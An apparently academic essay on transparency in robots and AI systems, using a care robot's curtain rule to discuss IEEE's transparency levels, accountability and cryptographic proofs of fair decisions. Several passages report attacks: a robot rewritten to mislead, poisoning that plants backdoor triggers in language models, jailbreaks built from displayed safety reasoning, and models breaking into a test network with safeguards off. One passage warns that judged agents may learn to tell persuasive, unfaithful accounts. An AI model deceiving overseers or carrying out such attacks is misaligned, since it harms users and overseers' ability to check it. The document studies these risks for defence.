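If the curtain robot comes with a manual, it reaches level 1 for users. Its spoken refusal resembles level 3, but the robot explains only refusals. When it opens the curtains for a distressed, undressed resident, she can't ask it why. A button that let her ask would bring the robot to level 3. Level 4 would not be much harder to reach, because the program could apply its three conditionals to imagined facts.

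For investigators, an ethical black box that logs the robot's sensor readings, decisions and reasons provides the content required for level 4. But the format of the black box is only a draft standard, and if an assessor doesn't accept it as an open standard, the robot drops to level 2 despite logging its reasons. A robot whose maker leaves the optional decision fields blank would also get level 2, although its log would be far less useful.

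The grades record whether a feature is present, not how well it works. The draft's definition of transparency requires information to be "honest", so a why-button that gives false reasons should not count. An assessor who only checks that the button produces an answer would miss this. A claim of compliance means even less, because a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, and the manual alone would be enough for that. Winfield and colleagues therefore want companies to report a level for each group, and to choose the levels they need by assessing the ethical risks.

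IEEE (2022) lists the standard as active. The IEEE board approved it in December 2021 and published it the following March, and the working group has no revision under way. Under IEEE's rules, a standard becomes inactive if nobody revises it within ten years. It is harder to tell how much companies use it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development includes it in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but a listing doesn't show that anyone has graded a real robot. Winfield and colleagues' two worked examples, RoboTED and a hospital vacuum cleaner, are fictional. Companies could probably use such a standard. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with five companies, conducted before the standard existed. All five were concerned about whether developers could see how their systems worked, but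 only three had taken clear action.

The groups don't replace the four senses. For the curtain robot, nearly every group has some use for every sense:

| Group | Traceability | Verifiability | Non-deception | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents and families | Who chose the rule | Assurance that it also holds at night | True answers and an honest voice | A reason in one sentence |
| Visitors and the public | Which norms such robots follow | Published test results | Notice that it is a robot with a camera | How such robots decide in general |
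| Certifiers | Links from the rule to the code | Proofs and tests they can repeat | Evidence of what users believe about it | Technical documents |
| Accident investigators | The rule in force that day | Whether the robot broke it | A log nobody has altered | The logged reasons |
| Lawyers and ethicists | Who approved the rule, and why | How strong the evidence is | Whether anyone was misled | An account a court can follow |

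A designer who thinks only about the senses of transparency might give everybody the same excellent explanation, while one who thinks only about groups might give each group the documents it asks for without checking that they are true.

### Whether four is the right number

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* contains a second list in its general principle on *Transparency*. The principle is that the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable", and it connects this with traceability, explainability and interpretability. The list omits verifiability and honest design, although under the principle certifiers should know how developers verified the algorithms.

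According to PANELFIT, the European Commission's expert group divides transparency into traceability, explainability and communication. Communication means that an AI system must not pass itself off as human and that people should learn about its abilities and limits, which covers much of non-deception. The group leaves out verifiability because it deals with reliability under a separate requirement. Explainability is broader than intelligibility because it includes the organisation's reasons for using the system. For example, a resident might well want to know whether the home bought the robot to protect her privacy or to save on staff.

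The computer scientist Virginia Dignum, whose work Vakkuri and colleagues summarise, lists transparency alongside accountability and responsibility. She applies transparency to algorithms and data, and treats explaining and justifying a decision to the people concerned as part of accountability. The robot's spoken refusal would therefore fall outside transparency. Vakkuri and colleagues add transparency of development, which covers who made which decisions and why. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) similarly distinguishes "assurance transparency", which concerns human decisions, from "machine transparency".

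These lists differ mostly in their labels, but they also differ in where they put the record of what a system did. IEEE's committee on values counts it as verifiability, and the European group counts it as traceability. The record is probably hard to place because it is a separate demand. A robot can have perfect trace links and a complete proof without logging what it did, or keep an excellent log while following norms that nobody can trace. It would therefore be better to count the record as a fifth sense. Further division gains little, since the organisation's motives, for example, are a question for the nursing home and not for the robot.

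### Transparency and accountability

A home could provide all the transparency in the table and still ignore the daughter's complaint. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, remarks for a European Parliament event, the researcher danah boyd (2016) argued that algorithmic transparency "creates false hope", is technically untenable and distracts from the politics at stake. People say they believe in fairness, for instance, but can't define it, and a system can't be held to a standard that nobody has made clear. In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford similarly criticise the assumption that people who can see a system also know how it works and can govern it.

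Both objections are sound, but they apply to openness in general more than to the four senses. Traceability partly addresses boyd's worry, because developers who record what they took "dignity" to mean give critics something definite to dispute. Intelligibility requires understanding, not just access. But neither sense gives the daughter any power. Winfield and colleagues claim only that accountability is impossible without transparency, which leaves open what else accountability requires.

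Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, help fill this gap. They review research on accountability from several fields and describe it as a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone entitled to demand it. Following the public administration scholar Thomas Schillemans, they divide the process into three phases. In the information phase, the account-giver reports what it did. In the debating phase, the other side asks questions and hears the defence. In the judgment phase, the other side reaches a verdict and may impose a sanction. Other remedies include correcting the error, paying compensation and making sure the problem doesn't happen again.

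Transparency mainly serves the first two phases. The daughter can read the log and question the rule, but she also needs a home that is required to listen to her and a body that can overrule it. In the Cruise case, regulators could suspend permits and impose penalties once they had the facts, whereas a family with the same facts and no regulator could only complain.

Cranefield and Oren are mainly interested in software agents that take part in this process themselves. Such an agent would expect to have to explain its actions, decide what information to keep, point out mitigating circumstances and accept corrections. A care robot could plausibly do all of this. But a fine or a reprimand would have no effect on the curtain program, so the judgment phase can only change its rules, and the home or the manufacturer has to bear any punishment and provide any compensation.

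Agents that expect to be judged also create a new risk. Cranefield and Oren describe two old meanings of "account": the financial record, which an auditor checks against clear standards, and the persuasive story that an official tells to justify a decision. A trained agent that does better when its account satisfies people has a reason to get good at telling persuasive stories. People should therefore compare its account with a log it can't edit.

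### Whether machines face a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that people often demand more transparency from algorithms than from one another. Nobody expects a human carer to describe the neural activity behind her decisions. She explains them by what she believed and wanted, and psychologists have found that such explanations are often inaccurate. Zerilli and colleagues argued that if people accept these explanations from one another, it is unfair to reject a machine that can give reasons of the same kind.

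Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that algorithms should meet a higher standard in some situations. One reason is that people more or less share the same "hardware" and powers of reasoning, as Charisi and colleagues note, whereas engineers can build machines in very different ways. A carer who protects an undressed resident from passers-by will almost certainly not wheel her undressed into the corridor. A robot that follows the curtain rule perfectly might do so, because nobody gave it a rule about corridors. Another reason is that a fault in the robot's software affects every home that uses it, while one carer's bad habit affects only the people she looks after.

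The four senses call for different answers here. Zerilli and colleagues are largely right about intelligibility. A resident needs the kind of reason a good carer would give her, and a description of the network's connections would not help. But the reason has to be the real one, and that is far easier to check in a machine than in a carer. The standard for non-deception should be at least as strict for machines as for people, since a manufacturer can design a voice to win trust and sell it to thousands of homes.

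It is reasonable to hold the robot to a higher standard of traceability and verifiability than the nurse. A care home can't prove how a nurse will behave, so it relies on her training, her references and colleagues who watch her work. Engineers can test a copy of the robot thousands of times before it works with a resident, and it would be strange to give up that advantage just to treat the robot and the nurse alike.

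## What openness gives an attacker

Someone who wants to misuse a care robot can buy one and test it as often as its engineers did, and everything the maker publishes about it saves them some work. IEEE warns against transparency to everyone, and hacking is the only example it gives.

Hacking is one of several risks. An intruder could alter the robot's norms so that it opens the curtains on undressed residents. Someone else could exploit the norms without changing them, for example by playing a recording of a distressed voice to get the curtains opened. A competitor could copy the software, or a nosy visitor could get private information about a resident out of the robot. "Accountable Algorithms", the article IEEE cites for its warning, gives an example of exploitation that doesn't require breaking into a computer. Tax cheats would adjust their returns if they knew what triggers an audit.

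### Altering the norms

A robot that can help people already has most of the abilities it would need to harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. They put two humanoid robots in an arena with a right and a wrong button on the floor. One robot played a human who did not know which button was right, and the other was an assistant that did.

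About once a second, the assistant predicted which button the "human" was walking towards. It then simulated five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. The simulation assumed that the "human" always followed the pointing. The program gave each player a value between 0 and 1 for every outcome, with higher values the further the player ended up from the wrong button. A single line of code determined how the assistant used these values to rank its options.

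| Value the assistant maximises | Type of robot | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| *q*(human) | Helpful | Pointed to the right button if the "human" was heading for the wrong one |
| *q*(robot) | Competitive | Walked to the right button itself, whatever the "human" did |
| −*q*(human) | Aggressive | Pointed to the wrong button if the "human" was heading for the right one |

The helpful robot and the aggressive one differ only by a minus sign. Swapping "dressed" and "undressed" in the curtain program would have a similar effect.

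Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that research on ethical robots also makes unethical ones easier to build. They consider requiring each robot to confirm its rules with a secure server and disabling it if the check fails, but doubt this would stop a determined designer or hacker. They therefore want legislation, and they argue that people must always bear responsibility.

The experiment is a demonstration with a very trusting "human". A real player would probably start to ignore the aggressive assistant after losing a few times. The experiment is also better evidence about dishonest manufacturers than about openness, because the researchers changed their own code. An outsider would have to gain access to the robot and then find the right line. Traceability helps with the search, since the trace links lead from the word "privacy" straight to that line. But in a program as short as the curtain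 rule, an intruder would find it quickly without them.

Verifiability helps the defender more. If engineers have proved that one version of the program follows the norm, an inspector only has to check that the robot is still running that version. If it isn't, the trace links show which norm someone changed and what it used to be.

Charisi and colleagues propose writing a robot's norms in a standard "Ethics Markup Language" and storing the file in the robot, where regulators can read it. They say the file must be secured against hackers. An intruder would need to change the file, not just read it, so the maker can let everyone read it and add a digital signature that reveals any change. Because the format is standard, a method for altering one company's file might work on every other company's too. In a trained system, such a file could describe only the guardrails.

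If a system learns while people use it, an attacker may not need access to any file. Charisi and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released in March 2016 that learned from its conversations. Users soon taught it to make offensive statements, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

Today's large language models mostly learn from text that their developers collect, but outsiders can add to that text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular phrase. Publishing exactly where training data come from could therefore help an attacker, although independent auditors need the same information to find planted documents. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could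 plant a specific moral norm this way.

If the component that guards a system's strictest norms keeps its parameters fixed while it runs, as IEEE recommends, users cannot retrain it by talking to it, as they did with Tay. But the norms are supposed to keep changing after deployment. Engineers can meet both demands by writing a new version of the component, verifying it, and installing it while the robot is switched off. If the staff decide that distress should override privacy sooner, residents may have to wait weeks for the change. The update process is also an attractive target, because an attacker who controls it can install bad norms.

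### Exploiting norms that work as intended

Self-driving cars provide the best evidence on exploitation. Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing immediately instead of waiting, and loses 100 if the car hits them. If *p* is the chance that the car does not stop, stepping out is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 100 > 0, so when *p* < 1/101, or just under 1%.

With a human driver, the pedestrian has to allow for the chance that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone. If the manufacturer has proved that its car always stops, *p* is 0 and stepping out is always the better choice for the pedestrian. A serious injury is far more than a hundred times worse than a short wait, but using a higher figure doesn't change the result when the risk is zero.

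*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) used game theory to analyse such encounters and predicted that pedestrians would be able to "behave with impunity". Millard-Ball explains in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) that a good way to win a game of chicken is to be someone who would rather die than give way, and a law-abiding car cannot be like that. He writes that a ride through town would resemble "driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children" (quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*).

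Millard-Ball does not think this would be all bad. Cities could protect the cars by fencing off pavements and punishing jaywalkers, or they could give more streets to pedestrians. Charisi and colleagues, who are more worried, suggest that children might make a game of slowing cars down, which could annoy passengers so much that someone disables the safeguard.

Telling people how a self-driving car behaves seems to encourage them to exploit it. *In the driver's mind* (2024) cites two studies in which drivers who had been told this accepted shorter gaps when crossing in front of self-driving cars. Studies that didn't tell drivers found no significant difference, and neither did the paper's own experiment on overtaking. The studies differed in other ways, so the paper presents the effect of the information only as a hypothesis. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*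 (2026) summarises research in which people followed self-driving cars more closely than ordinary ones. This could be exploitation, but a smooth, predictable car may also be easier to follow.

Pedestrians also respond to differences in risk. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* reports an experiment in which people broke the rules more often in front of automated vehicles when the vehicles posed less risk than human drivers. Some participants said they had crossed "without hesitation" because they relied on the vehicle to be passive.

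One possible defence is to make the vehicle less predictable. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 volunteers each cross 20 times in front of a small self-driving vehicle. When a collision was possible, the vehicle chose at random every half second between full speed and half speed. The odds depended on how close the vehicle and the pedestrian were to the crossing point, and the vehicle was never certain to give way. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle in 43%.

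For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the volunteers had to take tiny steps, so the figures are weak evidence about real traffic. A passenger could also stop the vehicle by releasing a switch, which happened three times. Each time, the volunteer admitted to deliberately testing the passenger. These volunteers said they would have been less aggressive without the switch, so knowing about a safety feature led them to take advantage of it.

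A random strategy does not have to be secret, because a pedestrian who has read the code still can't tell what the car will do next. However, to deter people from stepping out in the crossing game above, the car would have to hit about one in a hundred of those who do, which is indefensible. It could instead frighten them by stopping late. If a fright has a payoff of −3 for the pedestrian, the car would have to do this more than a quarter of the time to make stepping out not worthwhile. The car could also pretend that it might not stop, but this would violate non-deception, and the bluff would fail as soon as someone read the proof. Fines are a better solution. A fine of 100 deters pedestrians in this game if slightly more than one offender in a hundred receives it, and it endangers no one.

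So far, city streets have not filled with pedestrians crossing at will, perhaps partly because real driverless cars do not always give way. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that a *Washington Post* journalist recorded more than a dozen cases of Waymo's driverless taxis passing him as he tried to use a crossing.

According to a manager quoted in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Waymo later made its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. He also pointed out that traffic rules can conflict. A driver stuck behind a stopped delivery van should not cross a double yellow line or block the road, and Waymo's cars now cross the line. The manager did not say that pedestrians had been exploiting the cars, so the change is only weak support for Millard-Ball's prediction.

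The evidence of malicious exploitation is clearer. The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes how a man in San Francisco stood near a Waymo, punched its windows and threatened to kill its three passengers. A taxi driver would have driven off, but the car is designed not to move when someone is close to it.

Intelligibility and verifiability help people who exploit norms, because they can learn the rule from an explanation and use a proof to confirm that the system will follow it. In the nursing home, a visitor could use a "What would you do if …?" function to learn that a distressed voice opens the curtains. Traceability helps the defender. If the log shows that the "distress" came from a loudspeaker by the window, engineers can trace the decision to the second exception and require that the voice come from the resident. IEEE suggests having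 a "red team" look for ways to make the system break its norms. The team could also look for cases like this one, where the robot follows the norm and still does harm.

### Copying the system or extracting data

The kind of explanation that the EU Court of Justice suggested, which says how different data would have changed a decision, can also help someone copy the system. Suppose a bank calculates a credit score by multiplying each of *d* facts about an applicant by a weight and adding up the results:

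score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d.

A competitor who sees only the scores has to submit about *d* invented applications to work out all the weights. If the bank explains a score by listing the weight of each fact, one application is enough.

Smitha Milli and colleagues extended this result to simple neural networks in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2019). They studied explanations that show how much a small change in each input would change the output. They proved that the number of explanations needed to copy such a network depends on the network's size, not on how many inputs it has. In their experiments, copying a network with explanations took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying it from predictions alone.

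Explanations can also reveal whose data a company used to train a model. In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2021), Reza Shokri and colleagues tried to work out from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in its training data. They found that explanations of the kind Milli studied could leak a significant amount of this information. If a manufacturer trained the robot's distress detector only on people with dementia, for instance, anyone who learned that a woman's voice was in the training data would also learn her diagnosis.

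Both studies used numerical explanations and models that are small by today's standards. A one-sentence reason from the curtain robot reveals much less about its software, but it can still reveal a private fact. If a visitor asks why the curtains are open, the robot should not answer that the resident was undressed and highly distressed, even if that is true and easy to understand.

For language models, the dispute is mostly about the reasoning they write before they answer. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it chose not to show users this reasoning, partly for competitive advantage. It also wanted to read the unedited reasoning for signs of manipulation, and said it therefore could not train the model to make the reasoning suitable for users. Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but warned that attackers might use it to find better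 ways around the model's safeguards. With its next generation of models, it began showing summaries of longer reasoning.

Evidence from 2025 supports both concerns. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, and the model outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics. Martin Kuo and colleagues used the safety reasoning that models displayed to design attacks on them. In one test, a model's refusal rate for dangerous requests fell from 98% to under 2%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Some requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, so hiding the original reasoning had not fully solved the problem.

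Protecting a company's investment is a legitimate aim, but it doesn't benefit the resident. Hiding the reasoning also leaves an investigator with less evidence about why the robot refused. Customers should therefore ask which of these reasons for secrecy applies to them. The risk from rivals and attackers is a reason not to show the reasoning to every user, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from an accident investigator.

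Intelligibility helps the attacker most here. Traceability helps the defender, because a developer who knows whose recordings are in the training data can remove the sensitive ones. Verifiability also helps the defender, because developers can try such attacks on their own system before release and measure how much it leaks.

### The case for open design

Many security experts distrust secrecy. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system except the key. A key is easy to replace after a leak, while a new cipher requires new equipment and training.

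Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under their principle of open design, protection should depend on keys or passwords rather than on attackers' ignorance of how the system works. Outsiders can then examine the design for mistakes, and users can convince themselves that it is adequate. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret.

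The principle works well against alteration. The maker of the curtain robot can publish the rule, the code and the proof, as long as it keeps secret the key with which it signs updates. The principle works less well against exploitation, because the crossing game has no key. A pedestrian only needs to know that the car will stop, and can learn this by watching. The random choices in Soni and Fox's vehicle are the closest equivalent to a key. The principle does not help a company that wants to prevent copying, because the company wants to protect the design itself.

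Ross Anderson questioned in 2002 whether openness gives either side an advantage at all. In large programs, the rate at which people find new faults after *t* hours of testing is roughly *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant. Suppose that publishing the code makes everyone's search λ times as productive. The maker's *t* hours of testing then count as λ*t*, which lowers the rate for an ordinary hour of searching to *K*/(λ*t*). But each hour of an attacker's work now counts as λ hours, so the attacker finds faults at a rate of

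λ × *K*/(λ*t*) = *K*/*t*,

exactly as before. Under these ideal conditions, open and closed systems are equally secure.

Anderson did not think real systems meet these conditions exactly, and he saw the result as a reason to look for what makes openness help one side more than the other. For example, the result holds only if the maker tests as thoroughly as openness allows. If a company publishes its code but nobody there reads it, attackers gain λ and the defenders gain nothing. The maker must also repair the faults it finds, and nursing homes must install the repairs.

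In 2004, Peter Swire distinguished four cases to explain when disclosure helps security, based on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The examples here are from the nursing home.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | The robot's colour and weight | The proof that its code follows the curtain rule |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | The hours when no nurse is on the floor | A newly discovered fault in its updates |

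Publishing the proof is clearly right, and so is keeping the nurses' hours secret. Deciding whether to disclose a new fault is harder, because the homes need to know about it but an intruder could exploit it. In such cases, Swire recommends sharing the information with those who need it for defence.

He also explained why secrecy is less useful for computers than for armies. A hidden pit may stop the first soldiers who reach it, but once someone has fallen in, the others know where it is. People who attack software can try thousands of times at little risk, learn from each failure and tell one another what works. Secrecy therefore does little to protect a robot that anyone can buy and take apart. It is more useful for protecting the arrangements of one nursing home, where an intruder may get only one try.

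### When finding weaknesses becomes cheap

Secrecy also protects a system because attackers need skilled labour to find out how it works. AI has reduced the cost of this labour. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had built as its hardest test of hacking ability. The institute had spent five months on the network and expected no model released in 2026 to break in, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

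The network contained no deliberately planted route for an attack, and the institute gave the models only their objective. They worked out the rest by forming hypotheses, running experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost:

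| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and some of the usual Windows protections were off. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into first, although they still had no passwords. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. However, the institute thinks the models can probably do more than the test showed.

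The test showed that a lack of documentation need not stop the models. It did not show how much openness would have helped them, because it did not compare a published design with a secret one. If a model can learn how a system works for a few hundred dollars, keeping the design secret protects the maker less than it used to, and it still prevents residents, families and inspectors from checking it.

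In Anderson's terms, AI makes the search for faults more productive for everyone, and the balance holds only if defenders use it as much as attackers do. The manufacturer has an advantage because it can search first. Twelve attacks like those of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost about $2,000 at the median price, so a company could afford to run them before every release. An attacker with the same model would otherwise later find many of the faults that these runs revealed.

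A manufacturer may repair a fault in a day, but a nursing home that updates its robots twice a year could remain exposed for months, and attackers can study a published repair to see what it fixed. IEEE recommends a public database of the undesired outcomes that particular systems have caused, including how people detected and dealt with each one. This would help other manufacturers avoid the same mistakes. If an intruder could use a fault, its details should go into the database only after homes have had time to install the repair, but the homes need a warning at once so that they can switch off the affected function.

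## Checking a system without publishing it

The maker of a care robot can warn nursing homes about a fault without explaining how to exploit it. Similarly, *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016), the article that IEEE cites for its caveat about hacking, argues that an organisation can prove it applied one fixed rule to everybody without revealing the rule.

They also argue that publishing source code, the text of a program, is unnecessary for accountability if a proof is enough, and that publishing it isn't sufficient either. Few people can read code, and even experts often can't predict from it what a program will do. In a trained system, the code shows only how the system learned. Even people who understand every line can't tell from the code whether that program made the decision about them.

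In one case, an employee of an American lottery association installed software on the computer that controlled the draw and used what it revealed to buy winning tickets. Publishing the official program would not have exposed the fraud, which depended on other software on the same machine.

### Procedural regularity

Kroll and colleagues call the property they want to prove procedural regularity. It has four parts:

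- The same policy produces every decision.
- The decision-maker fixes and records the policy before knowing whom it will affect.
- Anyone who has the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
- Nobody with an interest in the outcome controls any random choices.

Suppose a resident's daughter complains a lot and suspects that the staff have told the robot to be less helpful to her mother. She can't find out from the published curtain rule, because the robot might be running a different one. Proof of procedural regularity would show that the robot applied the same policy to her mother as to everyone else.

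The condition on random choices matters for machines like Soni and Fox's vehicle, which decides at random whether to slow down for a pedestrian. If such a car hits someone, its maker could blame bad luck, whatever really happened. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software calculate all its random choices from a single number, called the seed. The maker commits in advance to one part of the seed, and another part comes from a source the maker doesn't control. Investigators can then recalculate every choice the car made.

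### The protocol, step by step

A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The maker combines its policy with a long random number *r* and publishes the hash, or fingerprint, of the two together:

*A* = *H*(policy, *r*).

Nobody can work out the policy from the fingerprint *A*, and the maker can't later produce a different policy that matches it. To open the commitment, the maker reveals the policy and *r*, and anyone can then recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches *A*.

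The random number is essential because people can guess short texts. In November 2026, a cryptographer who had seen an unpublished Anthropic paper posted a hash of its 16-word title without a random number, so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael Debono used AI models to guess titles until one matched. *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (The Block, 2026) confirms the match, but the two sources disagree on who the cryptographer was. Aaronson names Charles Hoskinson, and The Block names Nadim Kobeissi. The curtain program's two facts, "dressed" and "highly distressed", have only four combinations, so an attacker would need at most four guesses. The fingerprints of a robot's log need the same protection if its entries are easy to guess.

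The maker has little reason to hide the curtain rule, but it may want to hide exactly what sort of voice counts as highly distressed, since a visitor could imitate it. Here is how the protocol would work for the refusal on Tuesday:

1. Before selling any robots, the maker publishes *A*, a commitment to the complete policy, including the secret threshold for distress.
2. On Tuesday, the resident asks for open curtains. The robot registers that she is undressed and not highly distressed, and refuses.
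3. The robot publishes two more commitments, *B* to those facts and *C* to the decision, each with its own random number.
4. The robot adds a zero-knowledge proof that the policy in *A*, applied to the facts in *B*, gives the decision in *C*.
5. If the daughter complains, a regulator or court can order the maker and the home to open the commitments, and can check that the contents match what they published.

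A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A simple version uses two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to a colour-blind man. A friend wants to prove to him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. The man hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or not, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would have less than one chance in a million of being right every time. If the friend is right every time, the man is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

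Proofs about programs use much more mathematics and are usually a single file that anyone can check later. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof shows that the program ran correctly, but a reader can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

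On Tuesday, each party would learn something different:

| Party | What it receives | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| The public | *A*, *B*, *C* and the proof | The committed policy produced the committed decision |
| The resident | The same, and the opening of *C* | The proof is about the refusal she received |
| A regulator or court | The openings of all three | The policy, the threshold and the facts the robot used |

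The decision also has to be in a commitment, because anyone who knows the curtain rule and learns that the robot refused can infer that the resident was undressed.

A commitment alone would not stop the maker from sealing nonsense in the envelope or claiming to have lost the random number. A court could punish either act and assume the worst about the contents, as Kroll and colleagues suggest. The zero-knowledge proof is a better safeguard against nonsense, because the maker can't produce it without a real policy that matches *A*. To guard against a claimed loss, the maker could deposit the random number with a third party.

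### What a valid proof leaves open

A bad policy can be applied consistently. If the robot kept the curtains shut for every resident who had ever complained to the management, each refusal could come with a valid proof. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a maker can also prove some properties of a secret policy. For example, a bank could prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. The robot's maker could prove that past complaints don't affect whether the robot opens the curtains.

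But somebody has to think of the property to check, and the cause of unfair treatment may lie outside the program. Kim (2017) objects in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because bias often comes from broader social processes. If men in a nursing home have learned to hide their distress, the robot will open the curtains for them less often, although nothing in its policy mentions men. Kim's objection is sound, but it also applies to published code. Finding the problem in the nursing home would require statistics about how the robot treats different residents.

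A valid proof also doesn't show that the sensor data were true. If the camera fails, the robot can still prove that it correctly derived its refusal from a false fact. A camera could sign its images to show that nobody replaced them, but it would also sign useless images taken through a dirty lens. The protocol doesn't reveal decisions that the robot never recorded either, so the robot should at least number its commitments to expose any gaps.

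The program that does the checking can also contain errors, as Google found in 2026. In March, the company announced a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects cryptocurrencies among other things, using far fewer computing resources than earlier methods. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that the company published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the method, so that others could verify the claim without learning the attack. The proof showed that a simulator had run Google's secret circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked the results and counted the operations.

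Trail of Bits found two faults in the simulator. It carried out operations with an invalid code without counting them, and it allowed steps that are impossible on a quantum computer. Trail of Bits used these faults to forge a proof that passed Google's check. The forged circuit appeared to use no Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive operations, but actually used almost six million. Google's best circuit needed 2.1 million.

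Google repaired the faults, and its scientific claims still stand. But the case shows that a maker with a secret policy should publish the program that checks it. That program would also be a good candidate for formal verification. Bischoff reports in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that Google's secret did not last long either. The announcement may have helped end the secrecy, because other researchers learned from it that there was something to find.

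### Proofs for trained models

Proving that the curtain program followed three conditionals is easy. For a neural network, the proof must cover billions of multiplications. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares two methods, using Llama-2-7B, an open language model from 2023 that is small by today's standards:

| Method | Time for the company | Size of proof | Time to check |
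|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, a full zero-knowledge proof | 388.3 seconds | 183 kB | 2.36 seconds |
| Lighter protocol | 5.8 milliseconds to commit | About 3.4 MB | 12.44 milliseconds |

The lighter protocol commits to the whole calculation, then reveals the values along a path through the network and the weights (the learned numbers) involved. This is a spot check, so it gives less assurance than a full proof. Each check also reveals a little of the model.

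Dividing the work also saves time. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a language model separately and uses hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. With enough computers running in parallel, the whole proof takes little longer than proving the slowest layer. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kB, but that figure is for layers up to 768 numbers wide, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model from 2019.

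Six and a half minutes per proof may be acceptable for a care robot, which can refuse at once and send the proof later. A company handling a million requests a day would need about 4,500 machines running continuously to make the proofs, assuming each took as long as in the zkLLM test. The company could instead commit to every decision and prove only a sample that an inspector chooses afterwards. As with clean tests, 300 valid proofs for randomly chosen decisions would show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all decisions were irregular. One machine could make those proofs in about 32 hours.

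Such a proof shows that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer, which is procedural regularity. It would expose a company that secretly gave some customers a cheaper model. It doesn't show that the model follows the norm about privacy, because nobody can point to that norm in the weights, so the inspector still needs tests. The proof makes those tests more useful by showing that the model the inspector tested is the one used in the nursing home.

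With a proof of training, a developer could commit to its training data, including the examples meant to teach each norm, and prove that training on those data produced the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long the proof would take for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters by measuring individual operations and adding up the times. It does not report a complete training run, and other users on the same machine could slow the work by a factor of up to 70. The method could one day strengthen traceability in trained systems, but inspectors can't yet rely on it.

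### Hardware attestation

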